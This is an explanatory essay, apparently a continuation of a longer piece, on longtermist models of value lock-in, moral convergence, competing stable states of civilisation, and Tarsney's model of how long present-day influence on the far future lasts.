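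The result depends on how reliable the review is. If each decade's review had more than about a 6.7 per cent chance of spoiling a good law, a long wait would make a good law less likely, even with no risk of catastrophe. Ord and Dai both base their hopes on humanity's moral progress over thousands of years, which suggests that repairs have outnumbered mistakes.

The model also treats a permanently bad law as equal in harm to a catastrophe. If the bad law were a permanent tyranny, it might be worse than extinction, and the founders should wait longer before making any law permanent. If it were only mediocre, they should wait less. Rivalry could also shorten the wait. MacAskill observes that leaving your values unprotected can seem reckless if you fear that fascists or communists will take over later.

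### Whether openness is itself a leak

If the review never ended, no law would be permanent. In the model, a good law would last 500 years on average and a bad one 100, so a good law would be in force about five-sixths of the time. That pattern could still be stable, as long as civilisation survived the bad periods and could always leave them.

But a bad law might give its supporters the means to keep it. If they had a 1 per cent chance of abolishing the review for good in each decade of bad law, a civilisation that started with a good law would lose the power to correct itself after 6,500 years on average, even with no risk of catastrophe. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping that power for a million years, it would have to reduce the risk of abolition in each decade of bad law from 1 per cent to about 1 in 160,000.

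Openness to revision is therefore a serious threat to stability unless something protects the review procedure far more strongly than the laws under review, as Article 79(3) is meant to do for democracy. The founders would then have to get the procedure right at the start, because leaving it open to revision as well would create another way to abolish it.

A society could also become less open to change gradually. Forethought's 2023 report describes people who first make society secure in other ways, then reflect for hundreds of years and slowly become more confident in their values. They might become less and less likely to change their minds without ever deciding to lock anything in. If the 2 per cent chance of spoiling a good law fell by a fifth each decade, the law would have about a 90 per cent chance of never being spoiled. But a society that grew confident for bad reasons would become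 just as hard to correct.

### Whether everyone would reach the same values

The dilemma would be much easier to resolve if everybody who reflected for long enough reached the same correct values. An open society would then correct its founders' errors and have no reason to change again. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this will happen. It would require most people with power to understand what makes the future good and to care enough to act on it.

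They consider present agreement weak evidence. People with very different moral theories all value health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support better medicine, but with very advanced technology they would create quite different lives. Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

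People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences in their moral views may grow as they reflect more. Two walkers who leave the same point in directions that differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but 2.8 kilometres apart after 160 kilometres.

Past moral progress is not much better as evidence, because people who judge history by modern values will find that it has moved towards those values. Many oppressed groups also won their rights partly by demanding them, but chickens cannot do that, and designers could create digital minds that never complain.

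If there are objective moral truths, people might find them through reflection, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think these truths could seem so alien that people would refuse to act on them. If there are none, people's conclusions will depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect, including how far they are willing to move from their first intuitions. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that even the order in which someone reads history and philosophy could change the result. The commenter suggests limiting the damage by tying future values to those of humanity in 2026, but concedes that earlier civilisations, had they done the same, would have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands.

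Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people who still disagree. For example, people with conventional ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way, while those who want as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies within reach. Both might get nearly everything they wanted. Such a bargain needs much less agreement about values, but it does need a political order strong enough to enforce it and to stop either side from using threats to get a better deal.

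In the model, certain convergence would eventually reduce the 2 per cent chance of spoiling a good law to zero. Until then, civilisation would still have to survive and prevent anyone from ending the review.

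## Which long-run states can be reached from here

Even if a stable order that lets people correct its mistakes is possible, it might never come about, because civilisation could reach a different lasting state first.

### Whether some stable state is bound to come

Forethought's 2023 report argues that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state should eventually end up in one, provided it almost never leaves. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the society has a 63 per cent chance of entering a stable state within 10,000 years and a 99.995 per cent chance within 100,000.

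GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that a society opposed to lock-in has to keep rejecting it for as long as the society lasts, while a government that favours lock-in could impose it indefinitely after only a few years in power.

The yearly chance might also rise. Forethought expects wars and shifts of power to come much faster after AGI, because AI systems can think much faster than people. If events moved a hundred times faster, a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year would become about 1 in 100. People might then have to make society far more stable just to survive and keep their influence for a normal lifespan. Once they could inspect AI systems and enforce treaties, making society even more stable might take little extra effort.

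Civilisation can have a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state only if such a state is possible. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident that no stable state is possible and 50 per cent confident that civilisation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of entering one each year. If civilisation then goes 5,000 years without entering one, they should be less than 1 per cent confident that one is possible.

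Even if a stable state is possible, the chance of entering it could shrink over time. Suppose it is 1 per cent this century and falls by a tenth every century after that. As with the falling risk in Ord's example, the chances add up to only 10 per cent, so civilisation has a more than 90 per cent chance of never entering that state. Forethought replies that if states that now seem fairly likely became permanently very unlikely, some minimal stabilisation would already have happened. This is true, but it makes the conclusion much weaker. For example, settlers scattered among the stars might be permanently unable to form a common government, yet everything else about their societies could keep changing.

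Features of society can also become permanent one at a time. If ten features each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance per century of becoming permanent, the first would do so after about 100 centuries on average, and the last after about 2,900. A ban on some weapon might therefore become permanent long before any religion or form of government did. The only stable feature could even be openness, as in a society Karnofsky describes that deliberately protects diversity, and even randomness, so that nobody can fix its future.

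Civilisation might also be destroyed before it becomes secure. Extinction is an absorbing state, meaning one that can't be left, so the prediction of eventual stability would be correct if civilisation went extinct, as it would if civilisation adopted a lasting constitution. If s is a civilisation's chance per century of becoming secure and d is its chance per century of being destroyed, its chance of becoming secure first is s/(s + d).

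### How rival stable states compete

The same formula works for any number of rival outcomes. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the chances per century of entering each stable state from today's unsettled condition. If these and d stay constant and each stable state is permanent, the probability that civilisation ends up in state i is

sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + ... + sₙ + d)

In each century, civilisation either enters one of the long-run states or faces the same odds again in the next. The probability that it eventually reaches a given state is therefore proportional to its chance of entering that state in any one century.

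Suppose the chance per century is 1 per cent for a good order, 2 per cent for a lasting tyranny, 4 per cent for permanent but tolerable stagnation, and 3 per cent for destruction. The good order then has only a 10 per cent chance of ever coming about, even if it is technically sound and could last forever.

Halving the risk of destruction would raise the chance of reaching some other stable state from 70 to 82 per cent. The chance of reaching the good order would rise only from 10 to 12 per cent, because most of the civilisations spared destruction would end up in tyranny or stagnation. Doubling the rate at which civilisations enter the good order would raise its chance to 18 per cent.

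Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* compares the search for a mostly great future to a voyage to an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to succeed if the island is large and close, the ship navigates well, and the crew can send out smaller boats to explore. The entry rate of a good order depends on how many arrangements would be good enough and how well people aim for them. Small experiments could help, as the boats do, but only if failed experiments do not become permanent.

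The formula assumes that one state wins everything. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that different groups may instead divide the future's resources. A good order might then get a guaranteed tenth of the galaxies instead of a one-in-ten chance at all of them.

### When an early advantage decides the outcome

A temporary lead matters most when stable states are easy to enter. Suppose two rival blocs each want to impose a different permanent order. Both have the same chance of succeeding in each decade they try, but one can start two decades earlier. If that chance is 1 per cent, the earlier bloc has a 51 per cent chance of succeeding first. This rises to 60 per cent if the chance per decade is 10 per cent, and to about 76 per cent if it is 30 per cent.

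The lead could also grow. In his 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that AI could make a country's capabilities grow super-exponentially, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, and that a small lead could then soon become decisive. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that is 1 per cent ahead of an equally fast-growing rival stays 1 per cent ahead. If each country's growth rate is instead proportional to its size, the leader will be twice as large as its rival after growing 100-fold, and ten times as large after growing 900-fold.

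An accident that put one country slightly ahead could decide which political order became permanent. But a rival could narrow the gap by copying or stealing the leader's technology, and shortages of energy or materials might slow the leader before its order became permanent.

An early advantage also fades if the states are not quite permanent, and how long each state lasts then matters more than which came first. Suppose an unsettled civilisation has a 2 per cent chance per century of entering order A and a 1 per cent chance of entering order B. Order A lasts 1,000 centuries on average and order B lasts 10,000, and the civilisation becomes unsettled again after either one ends. If nothing ever destroys the civilisation, it has a two-thirds chance of entering A first, but in the long run it will spend about 83 per cent of its time in B and 17 per cent in A.

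### What the published judgements refer to

Few writers have given numerical estimates for any of this. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates with different conditions, time horizons or endpoints cannot be combined directly, and the judgements about lasting stability differ in all three.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give two estimates of how likely it is that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, one of more likely than not and one of at least 20 per cent. Both assume that AGI exists and that aliens do not interfere. The estimates cover only whether such a society is possible. Even if it certainly is, it might have almost no chance of coming about.

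MacAskill predicts that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This estimate already accounts for his uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive, for which he cites forecasts on the website Metaculus of a 77 per cent chance by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. If, for example, the future will be either good or worthless, with equal chances, a one-third fall in variance could mean that events this century move the chance of a good future from 50 per cent to either 79 or 21 per cent. That would be a very large effect, but the outcome would still be far from settled.

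In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik considers a civilisation that prevents all changes to its goals except those it approves of on the basis of its current goals. He thinks agents would have a strong incentive to achieve this but would find it very hard, especially in chaotic systems. He is unsure whether a superintelligent civilisation ever would. Even if one did, its goals might already have drifted so far from present human values that the stable state would preserve nothing people care about today.

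Karnofsky considers lock-in a serious possibility but gives no probability for it. He calls his own earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says most of his case for this being the most important century would survive without it. He thinks military competition between societies is the past source of instability that technology is least likely to remove. Competition could still lead to a predictable result that nobody chose, in which the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings fill most of the galaxy.

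Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable, because firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan and their values still often change. He thinks MacAskill's argument requires a single AI to become vastly more capable than everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely.

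Forethought's 2023 report answers part of this. The institution it describes relies on checks against stored originals as well as on immortality, and a coalition could set it up without one AI overtaking everyone else. But the report does not claim that such a coalition is likely, so Hanson's doubts about the path remain.

Hanson also warns that a central authority strong enough to limit competition and protect a long reflection might itself lock in bad values. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under open competition. Measures meant to keep the future open could therefore make a civilisation more likely to enter a bad stable state in any given period.

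### How long today's influence would last

Even if civilisation enters a stable state, people today might have no lasting effect on which one it enters. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney models how quickly unforeseen events would erase our influence. He uses the model to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future.

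Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to reduce existential risk would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in 1,000 years, when the far future begins in his model. Later events could cancel that difference. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the money helped save. Or, if humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place.

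He assumes that such events occur at a constant combined rate r per year, so the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit of the money spent on existential risk is

p × ∫ [v_E + v_S × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

where the integral adds up every year from the start of the far future until the universe can no longer support life. Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, v_E is the value produced on Earth each year, v_S is the yearly value produced around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t.

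| Quantity | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of survival, p | 2 in 100 trillion |
| Value on Earth, v_E | 6 billion years of healthy life per year |
| Value per settled star, v_S | 300 million years of healthy life per year |
| Start of space settlement | 1,000 years from now |
| Speed of settlement | A tenth of the speed of light |
| Stars within 130,000 light years | About 200 billion |
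| End of life in the universe | 100 trillion years |

Tarsney gets p by assuming that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its work to that goal. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work. He chose most of the figures to be unfavourable to longtermism, and left r open because he found no good way to estimate it.

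In this model, spending on existential risk does more good if r, the rate of events that cancel today's influence, is below 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years on average. At that rate, the expected benefit is greatest about 22,000 years into the future. There is only a 5 per cent chance that today's influence will still matter then, but the benefit would be large because settlers could have reached many stars.

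If humanity never leaves the solar system, the formula's term for stars is zero. The money then adds p × v_E, or 0.00012 years of healthy life, for each year that its influence lasts. To match 10,000 years of healthy life, the influence would have to last about 83 million years on average, which requires r below 0.000000012 a year. This threshold depends heavily on the cautious assumptions. If p were 1 in 10 billion and people in the solar system produced a hundred times as much value as today, any r below 0.6 per cent a year would be enough.

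Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for longtermism, because a tenfold reduction in r can multiply the benefit by 10,000. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance that r is one in a million or less. The expected benefit is then at least 47 times that of the health programmes. Tarsney concludes that longtermism passes his test if we simply maximise expected value. But the case for it may depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits, and many people doubt that we should base our choices on such probabilities. He tentatively suggests that we should also think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

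*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* assumes a much higher rate of change, with a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes too much for anyone to assess a policy's effects. In Tarsney's model, that rate would make the spending on existential risk worth less than a millionth as much as the health programmes. But the two rates measure different things, since humanity's survival could still matter after a change that made it impossible to assess a research grant.

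Tarsney's r includes both the rate at which civilisation would lose a good state and the rate at which it would reach that state anyway. A state can therefore be very stable without giving its founders much lasting influence. Suppose civilisation would lose a good state only once in a million years, but without today's efforts would reach it a thousand years later on average. Those efforts would matter for only about a thousand years. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for reforming values and institutions than for preventing extinction, because later generations could more easily undo those reforms or make them anyway.

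### Why one history reveals so little

Forethought's five claims describe three kinds of future. In an open future, society never settles into a stable state. In a convergent future, it ends up in much the same state wherever it starts. In a contingent future, early events determine which state it settles into.

Forethought imagines an observer of millions of civilisations. That observer could tell whether the future is convergent, contingent or open by looking at the survivors twice, a million years apart. If it is convergent, old civilisations will resemble one another. If it is contingent, they will differ from one another, but each will look much as it did the first time. If it is open, each will have changed since the first look. Humans can study only the first few thousand years of one civilisation.

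If stable states require AGI, we would expect the unsettled past we observe under all three kinds of future, so that past isn't evidence for one over the others. Even if earlier societies could have entered a stable state, history is weak evidence. Five thousand years without one show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance was below about 0.06 per cent a year. At 0.06 per cent, civilisation would almost certainly enter one within the next 10,000 years, but the same history is also consistent with a chance of zero.

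Examples of long-lasting influence are also hard to interpret. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might have given some of their values an extremely long future by writing them into a constitution. Those values have lasted, in modified form, for about 250 years. The founders' choices may have mattered a great deal, or liberal values might have spread anyway. To tell which, we would need to see the same world without that constitution.

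MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls three claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic today, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows early plasticity followed by rigidity. Evidence that some institutions have followed this pattern would not show that a whole civilisation does.

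Separate societies provide a few natural experiments. People in the Americas developed farming, cities and writing independently of the Old World, which is some evidence of convergence. But both populations belonged to the same species and faced similar practical problems, and neither had technology that might make values permanent.

Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, and shorter-range forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. He also notes that human societies may be chaotic, so that tiny differences have large effects later. If so, the long-run outcome could depend on what people do now, even though nobody could tell which actions would improve it.

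Evidence about particular mechanisms would be more useful than another century of history. Researchers could give AI systems different starting values, let them reflect for a long time, and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be evidence for convergence, unless it came only from shared training. Testing whether goals survive thousands of successions and learning more about whether advanced weapons favour attack or defence would help to distinguish a contingent future from an open one. Alien civilisations could provide more cases to study, but astronomers have not found any.
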